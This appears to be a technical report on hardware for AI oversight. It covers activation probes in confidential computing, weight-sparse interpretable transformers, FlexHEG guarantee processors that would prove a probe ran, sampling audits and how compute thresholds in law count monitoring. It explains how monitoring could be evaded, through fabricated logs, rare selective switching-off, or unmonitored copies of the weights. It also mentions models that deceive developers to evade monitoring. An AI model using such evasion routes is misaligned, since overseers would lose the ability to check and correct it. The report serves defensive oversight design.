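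Running the monitor on the GPU avoids the link, but confidential computing mode makes the GPU harder to share. The operations guide lists Multi-Process Service, which lets several programs use one GPU at the same time, and Multi-Instance GPU, which divides a GPU into partitions, as unsupported. A separate monitoring program would have to take turns with the model or use its own GPU. A probe inside the serving engine avoids both the link and the difficulty of sharing the GPU.

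### Activations as private data

Activations can reveal what a user wrote. Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty*, recovered users' prompts and the model's answers almost word for word from a model running in a confidential virtual machine. Their reconstructions scored above 0.95 out of 1 on BLEU, a measure of how closely two texts match. They needed only partial information about fewer than 0.03% of the neurons in the model's MLP blocks.

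The model ran on an Intel processor, not an Nvidia GPU, and the leak depended on a particular optimisation in its serving software. The result shows how little an intruder may need, but it doesn't show that Nvidia's mode leaks in the same way. Jo and colleagues also cite earlier work that reconstructed text from full activation values. Those methods assume that the attacker helps run the model or acts as an auditor, and oversight would require that kind of access.

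An operator should therefore protect stored activations as carefully as the conversations. Removing names and account numbers from the text would not help if the activations came from the original text. A hardware port that let overseers read activations from outside would also be useful to spies, criminals and dishonest employees, and it would undo the protection that confidential mode gives customers.

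Keeping the monitor inside the protected machine reduces this risk, because a probe's score reveals far less about the text than the activations do. An overseer who needs more could recompute the activations of a flagged conversation, which would expose one user's data instead of everyone's.

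## Inspectable model designs that run slowly on present chips

Hardware also influences which models developers build. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says a research idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Hooker warns that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to try ideas that don't suit them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this argument to generative AI and suggests that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect other kinds of model. The worry for oversight is that developers might pass over a design people could easily inspect because it runs slowly on today's chips.

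### Transformers made mostly of zeros

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero. Each neuron connects to thousands of others and usually responds to several unrelated things. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers whose neurons have only a few connections each. The method works like this:

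1. Training starts with a dense model that learns to predict the next token of Python code.
2. After each update, the software keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero.
3. The share of weights it keeps shrinks over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 stays nonzero.

Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of Python, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected neurons and channels, that could still do it. Their pruning program learns which parts of the model to switch off, with penalties for errors and for circuit size, and freezes those parts at their average values. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted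 text equally well. Switching off only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, which showed that the model depended on it.

The circuit for closing strings has just 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quote, another identifies it as single or double, and a later attention head copies that information to the end of the string. Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over the whole text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal and cause mistakes. Very long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

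This has worked only in small models. Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still called this a challenge in November 2026. Llama-3.1-8B has at least a hundred times as many weights.

### How far to trust the circuits

A small circuit can be misleading. A 2026 replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed on simple English tasks that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But pruning also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model had to write "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10. In another test, the full model was right 81% of the time on a type of prompt left out of the pruning data, while many of the pruned circuits got nearly all of these prompts wrong,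 so the full model must have been using some other mechanism. The replication set unused parts to zero instead of their averages, which may have made the problem worse. It criticizes the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights without pruning. They had a language model describe when each weight mattered, then checked the description on new text. In the OpenAI model, 15% of the nonzero weights passed the strictest check. In a pair of models with the same architecture, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparse training seems to help, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short explanation.

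### Why scattered zeros waste a GPU

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability, and most of that compute goes to multiplying by zero.

A GPU does most of its matrix arithmetic in tensor cores, which work on tiles, or rectangular blocks of a matrix. The chip can skip a tile only if every value in it is zero. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPU program whose tiles each hold 64 × 128 weights, or 8,192. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, at random positions, the average tile of this size contains about 8 nonzero weights. The chance that a tile is empty is 0.999⁸¹⁹², or about 1 in 3,600, so the GPU has to process nearly all the tiles.

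The GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, called CUDA cores, can skip individual zeros. But on an H100 they do about 60 trillion operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for the tensor cores, so a thousandfold reduction in arithmetic would make the computation at most about 60 times faster. Gao and colleagues found that CUDA cores were faster than tensor cores only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. They did not use programs that skip zeros for training. Part of the work in training stays dense anyway, because the software computes an update for every weight, including the zeros, to choose which weights to keep.

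In unstructured sparsity, a model's zero weights can fall anywhere. Structured sparsity restricts their positions so that the hardware can take advantage of them. Nvidia's tensor cores support a 2:4 pattern, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The chip stores the other two with short labels for their positions and skips the zeros, which at best doubles the speed. *SlideSparse* (2026) measured the speedup on an A100 with matrices from a small Llama model. Multiplication with the sparse matrices was 1.16 times as fast as with dense ones when the GPU processed 64 tokens together, and twice as fast with 8,192.

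The 2:4 pattern helps little with OpenAI's sparsest models, because the chip would still process about 500 numbers for each nonzero weight. It is also awkward in training. *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that the backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights, uses each matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so the zeros no longer fit the pattern the hardware requires.

Restricting the zeros can also make a model worse. Lu and colleagues list results for an older Llama model with 7 billion weights, pruned after training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

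| Weights removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 5.47 |
| 50%, anywhere | 6.88 |
| 50%, in the 2:4 pattern | 11.3 |
| 70%, anywhere | 68.8 |

The last row also shows why Gao and colleagues could not simply prune a finished model until only 1 weight in 1,000 remained. Lu and colleagues' program for scattered zeros is the first to beat ordinary dense multiplication on GPUs with HBM when half the weights are zero. It is faster only in decode, where reading fewer weights saves time, and is slower than dense multiplication in prefill.

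GPUs can handle zeros more easily when the zeros fill whole blocks. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) tested layers that combine a compact dense part with a matrix in which only 5% of the weights are nonzero. With blocks of 16 × 16 weights, these layers ran 1.49 times as fast as dense ones, and with blocks of 64 × 64, 2.33 times as fast. But a 64 × 64 block connects 64 neurons to 64 others, which could bring back the tangled connections that sparse training is meant to remove.

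### Would a purpose-built chip help?

Gao and colleagues argue that no chip could make sparse models as efficient as dense ones. In many dense accelerators, numbers pass between neighbouring arithmetic units in a fixed order. A chip for scattered weights must be able to send any weight to whichever unit needs it, and the wiring for this takes up space that could hold more arithmetic units.

Most published designs have this overhead. *Enabling Unstructured Sparse Acceleration on Structured Sparse Accelerators* (2024) lists three chips that needed 32% to 38% more area than dense ones, and *Systolic Sparse Tensor Slices* (2025) cites an energy increase of up to 71%. *VUSA* (2025) is an exception and reports a smaller area, because its design has fewer physical multipliers.

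In *Sparse-on-Dense*, Yoon, Ryu and Kim (2026) compared the two approaches by modelling the same sparse networks on a dense array, which multiplies by every zero, and on chips designed to skip zeros. For a given chip area, the dense array usually did better. The main exception was ESE, a design for sparse weights, which was 1.8 times as fast as the dense array when 10% of the weights were nonzero. It lost this lead when more than about 20% were nonzero.

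These figures give a rough estimate of the wiring penalty. At 10% density, only 10 of every 100 multiplications in the dense array are useful. ESE is 1.8 times as fast, so it does about 18 useful multiplications in the same area and time. With a dense model, all 100 would be useful, which is five or six times as many. Gao and colleagues are therefore probably right that sparse models can't catch up, but the gap could be much smaller than 100 to 1,000 times. If a model has 1 nonzero weight in 1,000 and needs 1,000 times the compute of its dense equivalent, the two models do the same number of useful multiplications. On a chip with ESE's penalty, the sparse model would then take only five or six times as long to run on the same chip area.

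That estimate assumes that the penalty stays the same at much lower densities, but Yoon and colleagues' density tests stopped at 10%. With very few nonzero weights, a chip does little arithmetic for each number it moves, so moving data may become the limit. The Cerebras CS-3, a wafer-scale chip, can skip individual zeros. Cerebras itself measured speeds close to the theoretical maximum for one large matrix in *Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment* (2024). In *Exploring Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on the Cerebras CS-3* (2026), Shah, Di and Becchi wrote their own programs for the chip and beat an ordinary processor by up to 100 times when 90% of a matrix was zeros. Above 99% zeros, most of the advantage disappeared because communication with the host took too long compared with the arithmetic. They streamed each sparse matrix in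 from the host, so a model that stayed in the chip's 44 GB of memory might do better.

### Bridges to a dense model

Another way to reduce the compute needed is to serve users with a dense model and train a sparse one to explain it. Gao and colleagues connected two such models with bridges, small networks that translate the activations of one into those of the other. A bridge sits before every attention block and MLP. During training, a computation can start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and the sparse model and the bridges are trained to keep the predictions the same.

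Gao and colleagues tested this on two pairs of four-layer models. In one pair's sparse model, they found a channel that distinguished single from double quotes. They changed its value from double to single and used the bridge to transfer the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect.

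A sparse model used only for analysis can be slow without delaying users, but someone still has to train it. Gao and colleagues suggest saving compute by training it only on a narrow, important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. The sparse model would also need activations from many places in the dense model (64 for Llama-3.1-8B). An auditor would then have to check that the two models compute their answers in the same way.

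### Designs that suit present chips better

Some other inspectable designs lose less speed. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Each MLP in the model has 8,192 neurons, and at most 8 are active for any token. A language model wrote descriptions of the neurons and used them to predict which passages would activate each one. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for random guessing.

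The dense model had 1,024 neurons in each MLP. The sparse one would therefore need eight times as much MLP arithmetic if a GPU computed everything, or about four times as much if the GPU skipped the inactive neurons' outputs. This is a much smaller increase than for sparse weights, but the model had only five layers and was trained on children's stories.

In larger models, sparse activations can even save time. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) made over 99% of MLP activations zero with little loss of quality, and sped up models with billions of weights by up to about 20%. Barez and colleagues describe work that also made attention sparser, by fine-tuning an existing language model so that each attention head attends to only a few tokens, with performance close to the original. They also discuss Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which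 replace single weights with learned curves that people can plot. These networks take more compute to train, and nobody has convincingly shown that they work at the scale of large language models.

Mixture-of-experts models use the most widely adopted form of sparsity, skipping weights in large dense blocks that tensor cores handle well. Developers adopted the form that suits the chips, which fits Hooker's account. Korznikov and colleagues note that the active parts of these models still respond to many unrelated things. Sparse weights also face obstacles besides hardware. Many neurons in OpenAI's sparse-weight models stop working during training, and a faster chip would not by itself keep larger models interpretable.

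### Does hardware favour unwritten reasoning?

A written chain of thought also makes a model easier to inspect, but recent models can do more of their reasoning without one. Developers have a reason to prefer this, because written reasoning is slow on present chips. In the earlier example of a model with 70 billion weights, an H100 serving one user needs 21 milliseconds per token, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning delay the answer by 21 seconds. Batching lowers the cost per user but doesn't remove the wait. Each token also takes up cache space, about 131 KB for Llama-3.1-8B.

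A model that reached the same answer without the extra tokens would avoid this overhead. But if its unwritten reasoning needs extra passes through the layers, most of the overhead remains, because each pass has to read the weights from HBM whether or not it produces a token. Present chips therefore favour models that do more in each pass, but leaving out the text makes very little difference by itself.

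Faster memory weakens the incentive, although developers may use the extra speed to run larger models. At Rubin's 22 TB/s, reading the same weights 1,000 times would take about 3 seconds.

None of this shows that hardware costs have caused the shift towards unwritten reasoning. OpenAI linked the shift to better text prediction, which developers have other reasons to want. Testing the hardware explanation would require evidence about why developers chose particular architectures, or a comparison of models designed for chips with different costs per token.

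## Proving with hardware that monitoring took place

A developer that has to monitor its model might tell a regulator that "probe P read layer L for every request". If the developer's own software keeps the records, the developer could fabricate them, so a sceptical regulator would want evidence from hardware that the developer does not control. The evidence would have to show that the chip ran the declared model, that P was the approved probe, and that P's input came from layer L while the model was processing that request. It would also have to show that no other chip served requests without P. This evidence still would not show whether the developer acted on the probe's scores.

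Attestation of a protected virtual machine shows only which programs it loaded. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) contrasts this with proof of execution, which is signed evidence that a particular function ran to completion on a given input and produced a given output.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) already specifies something similar for monitors that read text. Its system signs a hash of the monitor, the model's signed output and the monitor's verdict on whether that output leaks private data. If the monitor flags the output, another model rewrites it, and a further signature ties the new text to the original. An outsider can then check that this monitor judged this output. Doing the same for a probe is harder because the probe's input exists only briefly inside the chip, and the system would have to prove where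 that input came from.

### The parts of FlexHEG

FlexHEG is the most developed proposal for evidence of this kind. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each accelerator in a secure enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small and ideally open-source processor that would read everything going to and from the accelerator and some of its internal state. It would sign "receipts" recording what data the accelerator processed and how. Guarantee processors could combine receipts from many chips so that an outsider learned only the final claim and no technical details. They could also block work that broke an agreed rule.

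Petrie and colleagues suggest that FlexHEG might verify that a deployed model was subject to "particular automated oversight mechanisms", but they give no design for this. They say more about evaluations, where the hardware could test a model without showing the weights to the tester or the test to the developer. Engineers have already built a prototype of this with existing confidential computing. The companion report by Petrie and Aarne covers the engineering, but none of its worked examples involves a probe or interpretability.

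The enclosure protects the guarantee processor and its measurements from physical tampering. To prove what a chip did in the past, the enclosure only has to show visible traces of tampering, but to guarantee future behaviour, it must also disable the chip when someone breaks in. In one design, a conductive mesh runs through the walls, and the processor derives its signing key from the mesh's electrical properties. Cutting the mesh changes those properties, so the processor can no longer sign receipts.

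Sealed hardware is difficult to repair. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training run for a large Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s. The run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected stops. They also think state attackers could probably defeat the best existing enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

For stronger evidence, Petrie and Aarne suggest an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through. An interlock could count the requests that reach a model and hold back an answer until some condition is met. This would not require trusting the accelerator's internal workings, but the interlock would have to keep up with the traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all PCIe traffic would take computing power equal to about 0.5% of an H100's, compared with 3% for NVLink and 11% for HBM. Ansari says it is an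 open engineering question how much routing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor would reduce performance.

An interlock outside the GPU would not detect a probe that runs on the GPU. The activations and the probe's weights stay on the GPU's side of the interlock, and if the probe is part of a CUDA graph, only the command to replay the graph crosses it.

### Where to put the guarantee processor

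Petrie and Aarne consider several existing components that could do the guarantee processor's job:

| Location | What it could read | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerator's die | Potentially everything on the chip | Proprietary design, which outsiders can't easily audit |
| HBM | Weights, caches and any activations written to memory | Little or no programmable computing ability today |
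| Network card | Traffic between servers, and HBM through direct memory access | An operator might falsify the memory readings |
| Server control module | Power use, and possibly HBM over PCIe | Off the main data path, so readings are easier to fake |

The GPU die is the best place to check a probe. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors for management and security, and one of them can reach everything in the GPU. A processor in the HBM would miss any activations that a fused kernel keeps on the die.

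Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising component for outside engineers, because data centres can replace it. Amazon already uses its own cards in servers with Nvidia GPUs. But a model that fits in one server exchanges little over the network except prompts and answers, so the card would have to read activations from the GPU's memory. Nvidia's confidential mode currently blocks that access.

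The card would also have to read each layer's output quickly. In the DMI-Lib tests, Llama-3.1-8B took about 7 milliseconds per decode step. The model has 32 layers, so each layer's output lasts about 0.2 milliseconds before the next layer changes it. The serving software could save a copy for the card, but the operator controls that software, so someone would have to check that the copy was genuine.

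### Running the probe on the guarantee processor

The guarantee processor could also run the probe itself. An outsider would then no longer need proof that the operator's own probe had run, but would still need to know that the activations were real.

Petrie and Aarne suggest a guarantee processor powerful enough to double-check one of the 192 main computing units in a Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the chip's computing power, though they say less might be enough. Suppose an accelerator running Llama-3.1-8B at full speed has a guarantee processor with the same share of its computing power. The model needs 16 billion operations per token, so the guarantee processor can do about 83 million operations (16 billion ÷ 192) in the time the accelerator takes to process one token.

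| Work on each token | Operations | Share of the guarantee processor's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 8,192 | 0.01% |
| Linear probes on all 32 layers | 262,144 | 0.3% |
| Autoencoder's encoder with 131,072 features | 1.07 billion | 13 times too much |
| A second 8-billion-weight model | 16 billion | 192 times too much |

Linear probes therefore fit easily by operation count. So does the nonlinear probe for Beam, which would also take about 0.3% of the capacity of a processor scaled to that model. The largest autoencoder that would fit on the Llama processor has about 10,000 features.

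Moving the data is harder than doing the arithmetic. An H100 at full speed produces 0.5 GB of residual stream data a second for one layer and 16 GB a second for all 32. A processor with 1/192 of the H100's memory bandwidth could read only 17 GB a second, so probes on every layer would use nearly all of its bandwidth.

Decode leaves more time for each token. An H100 serving 64 users generates about 4,300 tokens a second, so the guarantee processor could do about 1.2 billion operations per token. That is just enough for the autoencoder's arithmetic, but the processor would also have to read the encoder's 1.07 GB of weights every 15 milliseconds, or 71 GB a second, which is about four times its share of the bandwidth. The processor could still run the autoencoder on a sample of tokens.

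### Four ways to check the claim

Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to check what a chip did: keeping logs, scanning the workload automatically, having the developer declare each operation, and restricting the software that can use the chip.

To support the claim about the probe, a log would have to record each run of the probe's program, along with a hash of the probe's weights, the memory the program read and the request that memory belonged to. The developer could keep the logs until an incident, or the regulator could receive them after a delay so that they reveal fewer current secrets. An auditor could then rerun a random sample of requests and compare the scores.

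Checking a random sample of records is a good way to detect a broken monitor but a poor way to detect selective evasion. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding a false record if 0.1% of records are false. If a developer switched the monitor off for only one request in a million, 3,200 checks would have a 0.3% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3 million checks.

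Automatic scanning infers what a chip is doing from measurements such as power use, clock cycles and memory patterns. It requires the least from the developer, but it would almost certainly miss a linear probe on one layer, which adds only about 0.00005% to the model's arithmetic. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that a language model running locally could review kernel logs. It might detect that the probe's kernel was missing, but not that the kernel had received the wrong data.

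The third method, a declared compute graph, suits the claim better. The developer states each operation and the blocks of memory it uses, and the guarantee processor checks the statements. Applied to a probe, it could work like this:

1. The overseers approve the model and the probe, and the guarantee processor stores a hash of each.
2. As the model runs, its software declares that layer L wrote its output to a block of memory. It also declares which rows of the block belong to which request.
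3. It declares that the probe and the next layer both read that block. This ties the probe's input to the computation that produced the answer.
4. The guarantee processor reads the memory and recomputes a random part of each result.
5. When the answer reaches the interlock, the guarantee processor checks that every token has a matching probe score, then signs a receipt.

With 1/192 of the accelerator's computing power, the guarantee processor could recompute about 21 of the 4,096 numbers in a layer's output for each token. If an operator substituted activations from a harmless conversation, nearly all of the 4,096 numbers would be wrong, so checking 21 should expose the fraud. Changes small enough to be mistaken for rounding differences would be harder to catch.

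The check depends on genuine memory readings and on access to each operation's inputs. If a fused kernel never writes its intermediate results to memory, the guarantee processor must recompute them to check even one final number, which takes much more work. Developers might therefore have to use slower kernels. They can declare operations in advance or as they happen, but mixture-of-experts models require declaring them as they happen, because the data determines which weights the chip uses.

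*KNOX* (2026) describes a method for protected virtual machines that links records of a workload's steps in a chain of hashes and covers the whole chain with one hardware attestation. A verifier can detect a missing, reordered or altered step. But a developer could run a workload without a monitor and still produce a valid chain, so the verifier would have to compare the steps with an agreed plan.

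In the last method, developers can use the hardware only through an approved framework. The framework's text-generation function could run the probe automatically and wait for the score before returning any text. This would make the rule easy to follow and hard to skip by accident. But developers constantly rewrite serving software to make it faster, and they would have to wait for the framework to support each change. The framework would also need a reliable way to identify layer L in a new model. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting an existing tool such as PyTorch, but warn that code not written for security may contain weaknesses.

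The overseers would have to approve a new probe for every model, whichever method they chose. FlexHEG could accept an update once a set number of parties had signed it, with fewer signatures required for minor changes. The chip could force updates by requiring a licence that has to be renewed regularly. If licences lasted three months, a developer could keep using an outdated probe for up to three months.

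### Requests on other chips

"Every request" is the hardest part of the claim to prove, because receipts from monitored chips provide no evidence about other chips. Petrie and colleagues propose adding up the receipts from a data centre, including those for idle time, and comparing the total with the centre's capacity. This works only for chips that the overseers know about. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) therefore propose registers of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, but expect that small amounts of unregistered computing power would remain available.

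They argue that this would probably not stop the system from governing the most powerful models. That argument is more convincing for training than for monitoring. In Shavit's example, a secret training run needed about 3,800 chips, whereas Alfano and colleagues served Beam, a model with 501 billion weights, from four chips. A few employees with a copy of the weights could run a model like that without the probe, and a group that small would be less likely to include a whistleblower.

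FlexHEG could address this by keeping the weights encrypted whenever they leave a protected chip and releasing the key only to approved chips with the required safeguards. Nobody could then run the model on other chips. But the developer would have to train the model on protected chips from the start, or at least prove that no unencrypted copy remained. According to Petrie and Aarne, an attacker who compromised a single device might be able to steal the weights.

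Cankaya and colleagues would instead record all traffic at the edge of a data centre. Their proposed gateway computes hashes of the incoming and outgoing data and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the operator keeps the data. It also rewrites packet headers and changes packet timing, because an operator could otherwise use either to send hidden messages. Later the inspector picks some hashes, and the operator has to produce the matching data and rerun the computation in a secure facility. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other, because optical splitters let both check the signals.

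Such a gateway would make it hard to leave requests out of the record. During the rerun, an inspector could also apply the probe to see what score a request should have received, even if the developer never ran the probe. This would help investigate an incident but would not prove that the developer had the score in time to stop it.

The operator would have to store a lot of data, because when a service sends tokens one by one, the packaging adds about 200 bytes to each, or 17 TB a day at a million tokens a second. The gateway would also miss AI agents that work entirely inside the data centre, at least until some of their results left. Cankaya and colleagues plan to describe further taps on the internal network, which could capture the numbers that chips send each other.

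### Alarms that nobody acts on

A receipt might prove that a probe gave a request a score of 0.97 without showing that the score led to any action. An interlock could ensure action by blocking every answer that scored above a threshold. But Beam's probe flagged 10.8% of harmless passages in agent transcripts, and a service that blocked that much ordinary work would be hard to use.

Developers usually send such cases to a language model for review. This second monitor is far too large for the guarantee processor, so it would run on another accelerator, whose guarantee processor would issue its own receipt. The interlock could hold the answer until it had a receipt for the review. The outsider would then rely on the second monitor's judgement and on two sets of hardware, and the user would wait longer.

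Hardware can also help prove that an alarm reached someone. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system in which a protected AI service must declare a report about a user before sending it to the provider. In a test, the report's text exactly matched the signed declaration, and the user and provider retrieved identical copies. A similar record could show a regulator when an alarm went out, though not whether anyone read it or responded sensibly.

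A receipt also cannot show that the probe was any good. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that many safety properties cannot yet be defined precisely enough for a chip to check. A chip could check a claim as precise as "probe P read layer L", but not "the developer monitored the model adequately".

### Cost, timing and readiness

Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers might accept FlexHEG adding roughly 1–2% to the price of a data centre in typical cases, up to 5% if regulation required it and up to 20% with high-level support. They do not estimate how much it would actually add. Rival states might each insist on their own guarantee processor, which Aarne and Petrie hope would raise the overhead only from something like 5% to 10%.

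They wanted the system ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for the rest of the decade. Building it into new accelerators would take longer. They estimate 1 to 4 years to change the leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace older ones in frontier development, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. If a manufacturer began at the end of 2026, protected chips would have replaced the older ones at some point between about September 2030 and late 2034. Replacing network cards or updating firmware might take only 2 to 4 years if it proved straightforward, but would give weaker security.

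Their estimates for the separate research projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the results. The largest project, designing a guarantee processor that other manufacturers could use, would take 10 to 40 person-years. A language for declaring operations and its accompanying checks would take about 20. The more advanced checks they propose include whether a developer ran evaluations properly and how long a model's chain of thought was. Checking that a probe ran on every request would be a further project, though it could reuse most of the same parts.

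Independent assessments are cautious. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses proving that a developer conducted certain safety evaluations. It treats the use of protected environments across many GPUs and servers, and the hardware changes this would require, as open research questions. In April 2026, Ansari rated FlexHEG's verifiable claims "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

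*Beyond Training*, from September 2026, gives the same rating, which it defines as roughly 5 to 10 years from readiness, to hardware certificates that tie each output to its input and the model's weights. It expects attested inference in protected machines within 2 to 3 years, because the technology exists and AI companies only need to build it into their services. It describes activation monitoring as still at the research stage and found no vendor offering it through an API. Mathematical proofs that a computation ran correctly would avoid the need for trusted chips, but for frontier models they still take orders of magnitude too much computing power. None of the twenty mechanisms in the taxonomy was rated adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

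Some components are further along than the complete system. Petrie and Aarne mention an early FlexHEG prototype that measures power at high resolution, though power readings cannot show whether a probe ran. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their gateway to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The system for declaring reports already runs on protected virtual machines and checks that the GPU is in confidential mode before starting vLLM, so a developer could add a probe to the approved software without waiting for a new chip. The resulting evidence would share the weaknesses of confidential computing, especially its vulnerability to an owner who can open the hardware.

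## How compute limits would count oversight work

Oversight uses computing power, so a legal limit on compute can discourage it, and how strongly it does so depends on what the limit counts. A reporting threshold on training lets developers use as much compute as they like but gives them extra duties once a model passes a set number of operations. A cap on training forbids runs above a set size. A cap or licence on total use limits everything a chip does, including serving customers. The laws in force in the EU and California use thresholds, while caps are still proposals.

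### Thresholds in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to assess risks and report incidents, among other duties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break the rules for these models, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

In an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) explains which compute developers should count. They should generally include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, such as compute used to generate private synthetic training data. They may leave out "purely diagnostic processes" such as evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They may also leave out the training of auxiliary models, and research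 whose only benefit to the model comes from the lessons people learn.

The annex doesn't mention interpretability or live monitoring, but the count probably excludes most of this work. Training an autoencoder to study a model leaves the model unchanged, and monitoring customers' use happens after deployment, while the count covers work done before it.

Safety work such as fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests does count, because it changes the model's weights and the annex includes all compute that contributes directly to such changes. A monitor that watches a training run is diagnostic as long as it only raises alarms. If the developer also uses the monitor's scores to reward the model, the exclusion may no longer apply, because the monitor is then helping to train the model.

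Developers can also count monitoring by accident. One of the annex's two methods multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. If a monitor shares the training chips, the result includes the monitor's operations unless the developer subtracts them. A run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations with a 20% monitoring overhead would then appear to use 1.08 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. The annex accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, so a mistake of this size matters only near the threshold, and many models will soon be well past it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed it within months.

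### Thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53, in the text published by Counsel Stack, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, defines the models it covers in the same way. Both laws count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, *The Frontier Act* (2026), uses the same threshold.

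Neither state's definition explicitly excludes evaluations or safety work. Both list only ways of making or changing a model, so probes, monitors and evaluations presumably don't count. But both laws specify only what the count "shall include", which leaves more room for dispute than the Commission's list of exclusions. Safety fine-tuning clearly counts, as it does in the EU.

Lawmakers originally planned to decide which developers New York's RAISE Act covered by how much they spent on compute. They replaced this with a test of $500 million in annual revenue, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Extra oversight work can't push a developer over a revenue threshold.

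These thresholds are more likely to encourage oversight than discourage it. New York requires large developers above the threshold to publish how they manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use. In both states, a critical safety incident can include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. A developer that doesn't monitor its models would have trouble noticing one.

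### Caps on training

Under a cap, the definition of training compute matters more, because a developer that reaches the limit has to stop. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a broad count that is harder to manipulate. It would include abandoned versions of a model and the training of any "teacher" model whose outputs the developer used. For example, DeepSeek-V3's developer reported direct costs of under $6 million, which left out the cost of training the stronger model that had helped to train it. The Commission's annex excludes such teacher models.

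Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, as long as it doesn't also make the model more capable. The exemption would cover tests for national security risks and, unlike the EU and state definitions, fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests. They warn that developers could present ordinary work as safety work, a practice known as "safetywashing". Developers would therefore have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that auditors could check.

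The proposal would also count multiplications by zero, because the hardware still performs them. This would be a serious problem for OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as equally capable dense models. Under a cap of 10²⁶ operations, such a model could be only about as capable as a dense model trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations. The exemption might not cover a sparse model that serves customers, because that model would be a product as well as a safety measure.

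### How FlexHEG would count operations

The definitions above rely on developers to report honestly. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that says it uses 80% of a data centre for inference and 20% for training when the whole facility is working on one training run. FlexHEG would instead count operations in hardware, using the interlock that all data entering or leaving an accelerator must pass through:

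1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on again to erase any stored data.
2. The accelerator's interlock creates a new identification number for the session and sets its count to zero. The count rises as the accelerator works.
3. When the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock attaches its whole log, which lists every accelerator that could have contributed to the data and the number of operations each has done.
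4. The receiving interlock adds any new accelerators to its own log. If an accelerator is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

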